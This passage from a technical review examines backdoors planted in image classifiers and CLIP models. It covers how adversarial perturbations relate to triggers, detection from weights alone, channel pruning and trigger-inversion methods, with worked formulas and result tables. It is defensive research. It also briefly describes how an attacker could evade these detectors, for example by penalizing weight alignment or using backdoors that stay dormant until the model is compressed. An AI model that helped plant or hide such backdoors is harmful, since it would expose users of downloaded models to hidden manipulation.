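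Abad and colleagues point out that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, which may not lead to the backdoor's target class. If a network separates its ordinary classes poorly, the nearest boundary will often belong to a similar class, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. In a more accurate network, ordinary boundaries may be further away, and the nearest boundary may be the one the backdoor created. Repeating both experiments at several stages of training one network would test this.

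The disagreement also matters for backdoor detection. *ABDP* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues) uses the link between untargeted attacks and backdoors to detect a backdoor and identify its target class. A defence that relies on PGD favouring the target class could miss backdoors in networks like those of Abad and colleagues.

### Similar features and a proof for linear models

Niu and colleagues also compared features in the last convolutional layer. They measured the distance from each backdoored network's adversarial examples to the triggered images and to the adversarial examples made for a clean network.

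| Attack | CIFAR-10: to triggered images | CIFAR-10: to clean network's examples | GTSRB: to triggered images | GTSRB: to clean network's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blended | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Input-Aware | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The adversarial examples were closer to the triggered images in every case. On GTSRB, the relative difference is large for Blended and for SIG, whose trigger is a fixed pattern of sinusoidal stripes over the whole image. BadNets and Input-Aware have the smallest relative differences on that dataset. The table shows no division between patch triggers and image-wide ones, and the attacks look much alike on CIFAR-10.

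Niu and colleagues suspect that PGD activates the same "backdoor neurons" as the trigger. But adversarial and triggered images may have similar features in the last convolutional layer partly because they share a predicted class. The model classifies many of these adversarial examples and nearly all the triggered images as the target class, and images with the same predicted class tend to have similar features just before the classifier, whatever led to the prediction. Measuring the distance to clean images of the target class would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared class.

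Their theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier and a trigger that adds the same pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training images. Let $K$ be the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the classifier separates the clean images. Under some further conditions on the margin and the size of the perturbation $\rho$, the part $\rho_P$ that lies along the trigger pattern satisfies

$$\frac{\lVert \rho_P\rVert}{\lVert \rho\rVert}\ \ge\ \frac{cA}{\sqrt{c^2A^2+(A+B)^2}},\qquad A=\ell\lVert P\rVert^2,\quad B=\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K},\quad c=\sqrt2-1 .$$

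More poisoned images or a stronger pattern increase $A$ and raise the bound. More classes increase $B$ and lower it, which agrees with the idea that a preference for the target is easier to find on small datasets. However large $A$ is, the bound never exceeds $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}$, or about 0.38. This corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees, with only 15% of the perturbation's squared length along the trigger. The actual alignment may be higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, which is how Niu and colleagues describe it.

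The theorem also predicts stronger alignment for stronger patterns, but in the CIFAR-100 transformers the faint BPP trigger aligns far better than the bright BadNets patch. A linear classifier responds in proportion to a pattern's strength, even when the pattern is faint, while a deep network can fail to respond until the pattern is bright enough. The proof also doesn't cover WaNet and Input-Aware, because they don't add a fixed pattern.

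### Alternative triggers and the backdoor region

Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a region in a network's feature space, and that the original trigger is only one of many patterns that reach it. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) had already proposed that a person could derive effective alternative triggers by studying a poisoned classifier's adversarial examples, without knowing the original trigger.

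Abad and colleagues backdoored two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, with the BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks. They computed the backdoor direction in the features just before the final classifier. In a BadNets model for CIFAR-10, they then moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

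This confirms that moving along the direction leads to the target class, but the curve is smooth because only a linear classifier follows this layer, so a step along any direction changes the class scores at a constant rate. Suppose the target class's score starts 4 points below that of the only other likely class, and a full step adds 10 points to it. The target's probability is then 2% at the start, 50% after 0.4 of a step and 99.8% after a full step. Any direction that favours the target class would produce such a curve, including one that represents ordinary airplanes and has nothing to do with the trigger.

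Although untargeted PGD rarely found the target class, targeted PGD usually did. With pixel changes limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 98.2% of images for BadNets, 97.0% for Blended, 99.1% for WaNet and 22.3% for Input-Aware. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that targeted PGD may have bypassed the backdoor, because it can make a classifier label a cat as a dog by using ordinary dog features.

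A second search also rewards movement along the backdoor direction. It tests whether a perturbation that follows the direction can reach the target class, and its results can be compared with those of the first search, which lacks this reward. As expected, the guided perturbations aligned more closely with the direction than the unguided ones in every setting. Their success rates were also high, at more than 99% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on CIFAR-10.

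Comparing the guided and unguided searches weakens the case that they succeed because of the backdoor direction. With a perturbation limit of 32/255, unguided targeted PGD did at least as well as the guided search in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset for ResNet-18. For BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, the success rates were 93.2% without guidance and 89.5% with it. If the backdoor direction were the easiest way into the target class, guiding the search along it should sometimes have helped.

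The size of the perturbation limit matters because a larger limit gives a search more ways to reach any class. The main text gives a limit of 32 steps for the guided results, which is an eighth of the full colour range and four times the limit that Karayalçin and colleagues used, but the appendix lists 8 as the default.

Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the original triggers, which made them predict the target class about as often as chance. The most important missing comparison is targeted PGD on clean networks. Targeted PGD routinely succeeds against ordinary networks, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a network has a backdoor.

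Their results suggest that the success of a targeted PGD search has little to do with the strength of the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, WaNet's trigger worked on only 60.3% of images, but targeted PGD succeeded more often with WaNet than with any other attack. It succeeded least often with Input-Aware, whose trigger worked on 88.3% of images. WaNet's low success rate also makes it a poor test of what happens in a network that has fully learned the warp.

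The same gap affects the results after repair. Abad and colleagues applied two defences, BAN and NAD, to their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match a clean network's attention maps. The table gives the percentage of images that the models assigned to the target class afterwards.

| Repair | Pattern | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
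|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | Original trigger | 11.7 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 21.1 |
| BAN | Guided search | 80.9 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| NAD | Original trigger | 8.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| NAD | Guided search | 63.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that repair disables the trigger and leaves the backdoor region in place. That may be true, but a network that never had a backdoor might score just as high. The search also computes a different alternative pattern for each image, so these patterns are closer to ordinary adversarial examples than to a trigger that an attacker can apply to any picture. Abad and colleagues say that a single pattern working on many images and networks would be the strongest evidence for a stable region.

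The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty about the ResNet-18 result. In the BadNets transformers, the cosine also rises at the last layer, after staying near zero through most of the network. Measuring only that layer could have suggested that PGD uses the backdoor direction, when it had mainly reached the target class by another route. Measuring alignment at several depths in ResNet-18 would show whether the cosine follows the same pattern there.

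### Triggers as non-robust features

Karayalçin and colleagues connect backdoors with a theory that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues published in 2019. In that theory, adversarial examples exist because networks learn non-robust features, which are superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data but that tiny pixel changes can create or remove. A trigger is a special case of such a feature, because the attacker adds a superficial pattern to the data and makes it predict the target class.

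BPP fits this description well because its trigger consists of tiny changes, and PGD often activates the same direction as the trigger on CIFAR-100. A BadNets patch is just as superficial, but it is too bright for PGD to reproduce with small changes, so it behaves as a robust feature. PGD can still disrupt the network's response to an existing patch, which may be why it reverses the BadNets direction much more readily than it activates it.

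Under this theory, faintness is therefore the important property, whether the trigger covers one corner or the whole image. PGD should be able to reach a very faint patch but not a bold image-wide pattern. The Blended results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with the second prediction, although only seven images reached the attack's target class. The transformer experiments don't test the first prediction because they include no faint patch.

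SSBA on CIFAR-100 shows that a faint trigger is not enough for untargeted PGD to find the trigger's direction, possibly because another class is closer. Targeted PGD would avoid this problem, but Karayalçin and colleagues used only the untargeted version. They already have copies of their networks with the backdoor direction edited out of the weights, so running targeted PGD on the original and edited copies would test whether the perturbations depend on that direction. If they do, the target class should be much harder to reach in the edited copies. The test would be most informative for models that still recognize the target class almost as well after the edit, such as those with SSBA triggers on Tiny ImageNet.

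## What each kind of trigger leaves in the weights

Editing the backdoor direction out of a vision transformer's output matrices usually disables the backdoor, so those matrices must contain some trace of it. Finding the direction required pairs of images with and without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also looked for the trace using only the finished model's weights, which may be all that someone who downloads a model has. Lin, Liu and colleagues note in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* that most defences need clean or poisoned data, and that those that need neither still perform much worse.

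### Comparing early weights with the classes

The network's final layer has 768 weights for each class $i$, which form the class's readout vector $c_i$. The class score is the dot product of $c_i$ with the final [CLS] vector, plus a constant. To raise the score of class $i$, [CLS] therefore has to move in the direction of $c_i$, which anyone with the weights can look up.

Each column of an output matrix $W$ is the vector that one hidden unit adds to the residual stream when it is active. The product $c_i^{\top}W$ has one entry per unit, which measures how much the unit would raise or lower the score of class $i$ if its output reached the final layer unchanged. In ViT-B/16, an attention output matrix has 768 columns and an MLP output matrix has 3,072, so each block gives 3,840 entries per class.

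Karayalçin and colleagues take the absolute values of these entries in the first few layers and compare them with a threshold $t$. Their formula counts the entries above the threshold:

$$s_i=\sum_j \mathbb{I}\left[\,\lvert c_i^{\top}W\rvert_j>t\,\right],$$

where $j$ runs over the columns in those layers, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In their description of the formula, however, they add up the values of those entries instead of counting them. They then check whether the top class stands out:

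$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max\left(\text{std of the other classes' scores},\;t\right)}.$$

If $Z$ is above 3, they flag the model as backdoored and treat the top class as the suspected target. The threshold $t$ also serves as the minimum standard deviation, which would otherwise be zero when no other class has an entry above $t$.

$Z$ measures how far the highest score is from the second highest, rather than from the average as in an ordinary z-score. A model with two target classes could escape detection, because $Z$ is zero if their scores are equally high.

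### A five-class example

Suppose a backdoored network has these entries above 0.2 in its early layers:

- airplane (the target class): 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30
- cat: 0.24 and 0.22
- dog: 0.23
- frog: 0.21
- ship: none

The table shows both versions of the score. For a second network, which has no backdoor, the only entry above 0.25 is 0.26 for "dog".

| Network | Threshold | Version | Top score | Other scores | Divisor | Z |
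|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.20 | Count | 6 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| Backdoored | 0.20 | Sum | 2.60 | 0.46, 0.23, 0.21, 0 | 0.20 (floor) | 10.7 |
| Backdoored | 0.25 | Count | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 (floor) | 24.0 |
| Backdoored | 0.25 | Sum | 2.60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 (floor) | 10.4 |
| Clean | 0.25 | Count | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 (floor) | 4.0 |
| Clean | 0.25 | Sum | 0.26 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 (floor) | 1.0 |

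In the first row, the standard deviation is well above the floor, so the floor has no effect. In the second row, the standard deviation is 0.16, so the floor lowers $Z$ from 13.1 to 10.7. At a threshold of 0.25, no other class has a score, and $Z$ is the top score divided by the threshold.

The difference between counting and summing matters for the clean network. If entries are counted, a single stray entry gives a $Z$ of $1/t$, which is enough to flag the model at any threshold below one third. If they are summed, the entries of the top class must total more than $3t$ to flag it. The floor also makes more sense for sums, which are on the same scale as $t$, so the verbal description may be closer to what Karayalçin and colleagues computed.

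### Which backdoors stand out

Karayalçin and colleagues calculated $Z$ for a grid of thresholds and numbers of layers. For WaNet on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the correct target class stood out in many combinations. For SSBA it stood out in fewer, and for TrojanNN there was no clear sign of a backdoor. The three patterns were roughly the same on the other datasets and poisoning rates. Overall, they found that WaNet and BPP were easy to detect, SSBA was often borderline, and the test did not work at all for patch triggers like TrojanNN.

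The test takes about a minute per model. Attention-based detectors such as the one by Huang and colleagues need a triggered image, whereas this test can reject a model before anyone uses it. Karayalçin and colleagues consider it worthwhile despite its failures, because earlier attention-based defences for vision transformers work least well against the faint triggers that this test finds.

Class imbalance doesn't explain why WaNet and BPP are detected. Poisoning gives the target class far more training images than any other class. If an attacker relabels 10% of a 100-class dataset, the target class ends up with about 11% of the images and every other class with about 0.9%. The extra images might lengthen the target's readout vector, which would raise all its entries regardless of the trigger. But TrojanNN's poisoned data has the same imbalance, and its target class doesn't stand out.

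The type of trigger may not explain this difference, though. WaNet and BPP are also the only two of these four attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure. Their models are also less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, they trail the TrojanNN and SSBA models by at least nine percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet at 10% poisoning, clean accuracy is 62.7% for WaNet, 75.2% for TrojanNN and 76.2% for SSBA. SSBA, the borderline case, has a faint, image-wide trigger like WaNet's, but its attacker only adds poisoned images.

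Results on Input-Aware could separate the two explanations, because its attacker controls the training but its trigger is visible and seems to reach [CLS] last. If its target class stands out as clearly as WaNet's, the training procedure is the more likely cause. Karayalçin and colleagues don't discuss how the test did on Input-Aware. They also don't discuss its results on Blended, which would show whether a fixed image-wide trigger leaves the same trace.

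### Choosing the threshold in advance

A researcher who knows the target class can check the whole grid of thresholds and layer counts to see whether that class stands out. A defender who doesn't know it has to choose one threshold and number of layers, or adopt a rule for combining the results. For WaNet, many settings work, so one chosen in advance probably would too. For SSBA, whether the target class stands out could easily depend on the setting. Karayalçin and colleagues don't propose a single setting for all models.

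Flagging a model whenever any setting gives a $Z$ above 3 would catch more backdoors but raise more false alarms. If a grid had 60 independent settings that each flagged 1% of clean models, 45% of clean models would be flagged at least once. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring settings use mostly the same entries, but it could still be well above 1%.

High thresholds are a particular risk. If all the readout vectors and matrix columns had length 1 and pointed in random directions, their dot products would have a standard deviation of about 0.036. Four blocks and 100 classes give about 1.5 million entries, of which roughly one would exceed 0.18 by chance. If only that entry passed the threshold, the counting version would give a $Z$ of 5.6 for a network that has learned nothing.

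Trained weights aren't random, so only tests on clean models can show how often this happens. Karayalçin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for clean models. The TrojanNN results show that the test doesn't flag every model, but there are too few of these models to estimate a rate. A better way to calibrate the test would be to train many clean transformers on each dataset and choose the setting that flags almost none of them. These should include models trained on WaNet's randomly warped images without the trigger, to find out whether the warping alone makes a class stand out.

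### Does the network write the target class early?

Karayalçin and colleagues based the test on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. The network needs many layers of processing to recognize an airplane in an ordinary picture. It needs much less processing to detect a trigger that is visible in single tokens, so one early layer could both detect the trigger and write the target class's readout direction into the residual stream. The residual connections would then carry this signal to the final layer. A patch trigger's signal reaches [CLS] later, so the layers that write the target class would come after the ones the test inspects.

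This fits WaNet, BPP and TrojanNN, but SSBA is hard to reconcile with it. In the CIFAR-10 models, SSBA's signal reaches [CLS] about as early as the WaNet and BPP signals do, yet SSBA is harder to detect. Early arrival therefore does not seem to be enough to leave a trace in the weights.

The signal can appear in an early layer without pointing towards the target class. The early layer might encode the trigger's presence along an unrelated direction, which a later layer converts into the class. The weight edits on CIFAR-100 give some support to this reading. Removing SSBA's direction harmed recognition of the target class much less than removing WaNet's or BPP's, so SSBA's direction seems to overlap less with the target class. TrojanNN's edit did even more harm than WaNet's or BPP's, which would also fit if the overlap arises only in later layers.

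Another gap in the shortcut account is that a unit can write the target's readout direction into a patch token without raising the target's score. Much of what early layers write goes into the patch tokens, but the network reads the class from [CLS]. The signal has to pass through an attention head to reach [CLS], and the head's matrices can change its direction.

Measuring the cosine between the backdoor direction in [CLS] and the target's readout vector at each layer would test this account. The cosine should rise early for WaNet and BPP, late for TrojanNN, and at some layer after the signal arrives for SSBA. Another test would be to check whether the units behind the large entries are active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones.

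The strongest evidence would come from removing the target's readout vector from the early output matrices alone. The weight edit used earlier could do this, since it can remove any direction. If the shortcut account is right, the edit should disable WaNet and BPP but leave TrojanNN working. The network should also still recognize genuine members of the target class, because the later layers could write that class normally. If WaNet still worked after the edit, the large entries would be a by-product of training and not part of the backdoor's mechanism.

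### Channel tests in convolutional networks

The idea of finding a backdoor from weights alone is older than this test. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that a channel that detects a trigger has to react strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it can be no larger than

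$$\sigma\left(W_k^{(l)}\right)\prod_{m<l}\sigma\left(W^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the most that a set of weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it adds nothing to the bound. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in the layer, which means that comparing channels requires only $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. The researchers treat each convolution and the normalization step after it as one linear layer, and they approximate $\sigma$ from the filter's weights arranged as a matrix.

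The method then deletes every channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. For example, if 63 channels have a value of 1 and one has a value of 3, the mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With $u=3$, the cut-off is 1.78, so the method deletes the channel with a value of 3. With $u=9$, the cut-off is 3.26, so that channel stays.

The table shows the attack success rate in ResNet-18 before and after the deletion, in percent, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

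| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 0.6 |
| TrojanNN | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Blended | 99.6 → 1.9 | 99.7 → 0.7 |
| WaNet | 99.7 → 0.6 | 99.9 → 1.6 |
| SSBA | – | 99.8 → 0.4 |
| Input-Aware | 97.9 → 9.9 | 98.3 → 8.7 |

Clean accuracy, averaged over these and some other attacks, fell by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet. The method works for both patches and image-wide triggers, and only Input-Aware keeps a success rate of more than a few percent. The method removes almost all of TrojanNN's effect, even though TrojanNN leaves no detectable trace in the transformer test. Whether a patch trigger is visible in the weights therefore depends on the network and on what the test measures.

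The cut-off is hard to choose for this method too. Zheng, Tang and colleagues used $u=3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ on Tiny ImageNet. Values of 3 to 4 worked well for most of their architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. They showed that sensitive channels tend to be the ones the trigger affects most, but measured this only for BadNets. The method also doesn't determine whether a network has a backdoor, since it deletes unusual channels from any network.

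Karayalçin and colleagues cite this method together with a 2025 re-examination, *Rethinking Lipschitzness Data-free Backdoor Defense*, and note that such schemes are tailored to convolutional networks. Applying them to transformers raises two difficulties. First, as in searches for "backdoor neurons", a direction in the residual stream need not line up with single coordinates. If it is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each carries only 3.6% of the direction's length, and none looks unusual. Second, the bound does not carry over, because attention weights, unlike convolution weights, depend on the image. Comparing the weights with readout vectors avoids the first difficulty because it uses known directions instead of single coordinates.

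The hidden units inside each MLP are a partial exception, because a non-linearity acts on each one separately, so a sensitivity test could treat them as channels. Running this test on the TrojanNN transformers would show whether the patch leaves a trace on the input side of the MLPs, where units detect features, even though it leaves none in the early output weights.

### Backdoors that avoid inspection

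All these tests look for side effects of ordinary backdoor training, which an attacker can try to suppress. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control over training could get round their test fairly easily, for instance by penalizing alignment between the early weights and the target's readout vector. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the model, so a user who compresses a model should inspect the compressed version too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard computational assumption, some constructions make the altered weights infeasible to tell from clean ones.

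## Recovering an unknown trigger from the model

Karayalçin and colleagues could compute backdoor directions because they had the triggers. Their weight test doesn't need the trigger, but at best it identifies the target class. A defender with a model and a few clean images can try trigger inversion. For each class, this method searches for a change that makes the model assign every image to that class. Any class that is unusually easy to reach is a suspected target. No search can cover every possible change, so every inversion method must assume something about what triggers look like, and that assumption largely determines which triggers it can find.

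### Neural Cleanse and the small mask

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 that many later ones copied, assumes that triggers are small. For a candidate class $y_t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot t),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $t$ is a pattern, and $m$ is a mask like Input-Aware's, with a value from 0 (image only) to 1 (pattern only) for each pixel. $L$ is the network's error on class $y_t$. The last term penalizes the mask's size, which is the sum of its values. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a picture of an airplane, and any network would classify the results as "airplane". The penalty favors small masks, but reaching an ordinary class still takes a fairly large one, while reaching the target class of a patch backdoor takes only a small one.

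On a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 patch needs a mask size of 9. A Hello Kitty picture blended in at $\alpha=0.2$ also fits the formula, with $m=0.2$ at all 1,024 pixels, but its mask size is about 205, which may be no smaller than the mask needed to make the model predict a class that has no backdoor. A warp doesn't fit the formula, because it moves each image's own pixels instead of blending the same values into every image.

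In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built from CLIP. They used Blended, with random noise as the pattern; WaNet; SIBA, which faintly changes about 3% of the pixels; and BadCLIP, which adds a faint optimized pattern to the whole image. This BadCLIP differs from the patch attack of the same name that Huang and colleagues tested. The table gives the mask sizes for Caltech-101, where each image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels.

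| Model | Mask for the target class | Share of the image | Largest mask for any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,875 | 19.7% | 17,354 |
| Blended | 575 | 1.1% | 20,204 |
| SIBA | 2,861 | 5.7% | 17,157 |
| BadCLIP | 3,836 | 7.6% | 17,530 |
| WaNet | 4,896 | 9.8% | 18,049 |

The clean model's "target class" is an ordinary class, included for comparison. An exact copy of a trigger blended at $\alpha=0.2$ would need a mask of about 10,035, slightly larger than the clean model's. Neural Cleanse found a mask of 575, equal in area to a 24-pixel square. The recovered pattern differs from the planted noise and is much less visible. Its SSIM, a measure of similarity to the clean image where 1 means identical, is 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the planted trigger.

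Both the blend and the warp made the target class easier to reach with a small mask, even though neither trigger is small. But a defender has no clean copy of the model and must compare the mask with those of other classes, which vary widely in size. On Caltech-101, Neural Cleanse flagged only one of the four target classes.

### Inversion in feature space

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) replaced the assumption about pixels with one about activations. They backdoored ResNet-18 networks with six attacks and examined the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for the backdoor. These neurons had similar activity in most triggered images, whatever the picture showed.

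Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into an early part $A$ and a late part $B$. A small image-to-image network $F$ applies the candidate trigger, and the mask $m$ now selects neurons instead of pixels:

$$\min_{F,m}\ L\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t),\,y_t\big),\qquad t=\operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big),$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \lVert F(x)-x\rVert\le\tau_1,\quad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\quad \lVert m\rVert\le\tau_3 .$$

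The three limits keep triggered images close to the originals, make the selected neurons respond alike to all of them, and restrict the mask to 5% of the features by default. Suppose a selected neuron outputs 1, 3 and 2 on three clean images and 7 on each of them with the trigger. This meets FeatureRE's condition because the neuron's output is the same for all three triggered images, even though the trigger raises it by different amounts (6, 4 and 5). The condition therefore differs slightly from the constant shift that Ahlers and colleagues subtract.

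For each attack, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and compared FeatureRE with earlier inversion methods. The table shows the percentage of networks that each method correctly classified as backdoored or clean, where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | BadNets | Photo filter | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95 | 83 | 78 | 58 |
| DeepInspect | 95 | 60 | 73 | 55 |
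| K-arm | 100 | 50 | 73 | 55 |
| FeatureRE | 98 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

K-arm detected all 20 BadNets networks but only nine with WaNet, two with Input-Aware and none with the photo filter. FeatureRE did almost as well on the image-wide and input-dependent triggers as on the patch. Reversing the sign of the neurons FeatureRE selected cut WaNet's attack success rate from 98.2% to 0.04% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that those neurons carry the backdoor. Training a network to evade FeatureRE lowered its detection accuracy on BadNets to 65%, but also reduced the network's clean accuracy by seven percentage points.

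*UNICORN* keeps the mask and pattern but also searches for the space in which to apply them. With $\phi$ for a learned transformation of the image, the triggered image is

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big).$$

If $\phi$ turns pixels into frequencies, a trigger like FTrojan's can have a small mask even though it changes the whole image. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average over eight attacks. This success rate doesn't measure whether the recovered triggers match the planted ones.

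BTI-DBF starts by separating ordinary features from backdoor features. *BAN* (2024) gives its first step, with $g(x)$ for the features, $f_L$ for the final layer and $y$ for the true label, as

$$\min_m\ L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big).$$

BTI-DBF uses a mask to select features that should be enough to classify the image correctly, while the remaining features should not be enough. It then searches for a change to the image that alters the remaining features and preserves the selected ones. According to *BAN*, the method's weakness is that nothing limits the size of the mask, so it tends to select every feature and leave none for the backdoor.

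In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but the pattern it recovered for Blended differed greatly from the planted one. It also failed on the image-wide trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), where the model's predictions for images with the recovered pattern were spread almost evenly over the classes. *Checkerboard* attributes this failure to the trigger overlapping with the picture's content because it covers the whole image. This is plausible but unproven, because BTI-DBF separates features, not pixels, and signals that overlap in the image can still be separate in feature space. A feature mask that selects everything would cause the same failure.

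### The best layer to search

FeatureRE works better when it splits the network at a later layer. Its average accuracy rose from 86.5% with a split at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.8% with a split at the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers separating features more cleanly.

Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *No Trust Issues Here* that an early layer worked best for a different kind of search. Their program, an entry in the Rayan AI Contest, had one minute to decide whether a network had a backdoor. It could use the network's weights and a clean sample 1% the size of the training data.

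One detection program, an extension of MM-BD, runs clean images through the first residual unit of PreActResNet18, just after the first convolutional layer. It then adjusts the activations there for 100 steps to make the rest of the network as confident as possible in one class. After repeating this for every class, it fits an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest. It reports a backdoor if a score as high as the top one would have a probability below 8% under that distribution. The program correctly classified 78% of the networks in a contest, one percentage point behind the winner. MM-BD reaches about 60%.

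The two results are compatible because the searches have different requirements. FeatureRE needs neurons that respond the same way to every triggered image, and for input-dependent triggers such a common signal often forms only in later blocks. The contest program doesn't need a common signal, and it may distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones better at an early layer, because freely adjusting the activations near the output can make either kind of network confident in almost any class.

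Nafisi and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of trigger, so their result can't show whether the early layer works better for patches than for warps. They also changed the starting point, the image size and the statistical rule, so the layer alone doesn't account for the 18-point gain over MM-BD. Because the optimized activations need not correspond to any possible image, the program can detect a backdoor without recovering a usable trigger.

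### What people recognize in synthesized images

A detector needs only a pattern that the network responds to, but a person who wants to understand the backdoor needs to recognize the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthesized images help with this. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

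- Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji or a clownfish, pasted at random positions with blurred edges.
- Four were styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, which style transfer applied to the whole picture.
- Four were natural features, for which the researchers relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut.

Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type. It omits three tools that averaged 24% or less overall.

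| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse | 20 | 27 | 9 |
| Image that most activates the target class's output | 62 | 6 | 45 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 |
| Patches from an image generator, adjusting its activations | 51 | 12 | 80 |
| Patches from an image generator, retraining it | 42 | 13 | 71 |
| SNAFUE, which selects similar patches from real photographs | 29 | 10 | 77 |
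| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 |

The strength of a backdoor doesn't explain how easily people recognized its trigger. The natural-feature triggers worked only 31 to 43% of the time, but people identified them most often. The style triggers worked 82 to 100% of the time, but people identified them less often than they would have by guessing, with all nine tools.

Most of the better tools can only make patches, which can show objects like forks and donuts but can't reproduce a change of style. Casper and colleagues let TABOR alter the whole image for the style triggers, and it did best on them, although its score of 27% is still poor. The survey format may also have favoured natural features, because the options for those were words, while those for patches and styles were pictures.

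The researchers then held a competition to beat the best overall score, 49% with all nine tools together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an improved image generator by Yun and colleagues set a new record. Entrants could also try to identify four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon.

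Nicolson's entry, one of the two perfect ones, produced words instead of pictures. It used CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations and measured how strongly each direction affected the target class. It then looked for words whose directions had a larger effect in the backdoored network than in an ordinary ImageNet network.

The organizers concluded that tools could now reveal patches and natural features but that styles remained "elusive". None of the secret triggers was a style, so the perfect scores don't show that tools can reveal styles. Like WaNet's warp, a style change covers the whole image and varies from picture to picture, but the style change is plainly visible. People would probably find a faint warp even harder to recognize, because an image with that trigger looks almost normal.

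### CLIP-Inspector and faint image-wide patterns

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. In the models that Jindal and colleagues studied, the image and text encoders stay fixed, and training changes only the text prompts and a small network that adjusts them to each image. Under the BadCLIP attack, the image vectors of triggered and clean images largely overlap, but the small network's outputs for triggered images form a tight cluster. A search that examines only the image encoder could therefore miss the backdoor.

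Their detector, CLIP-Inspector, makes almost the opposite assumption to Neural Cleanse. It lets the pattern cover every pixel but limits each change to 4 steps out of 255. For each class $c$, it looks for one pattern $\delta_c$ that works on 1,000 unlabelled photographs $D$ of other things:

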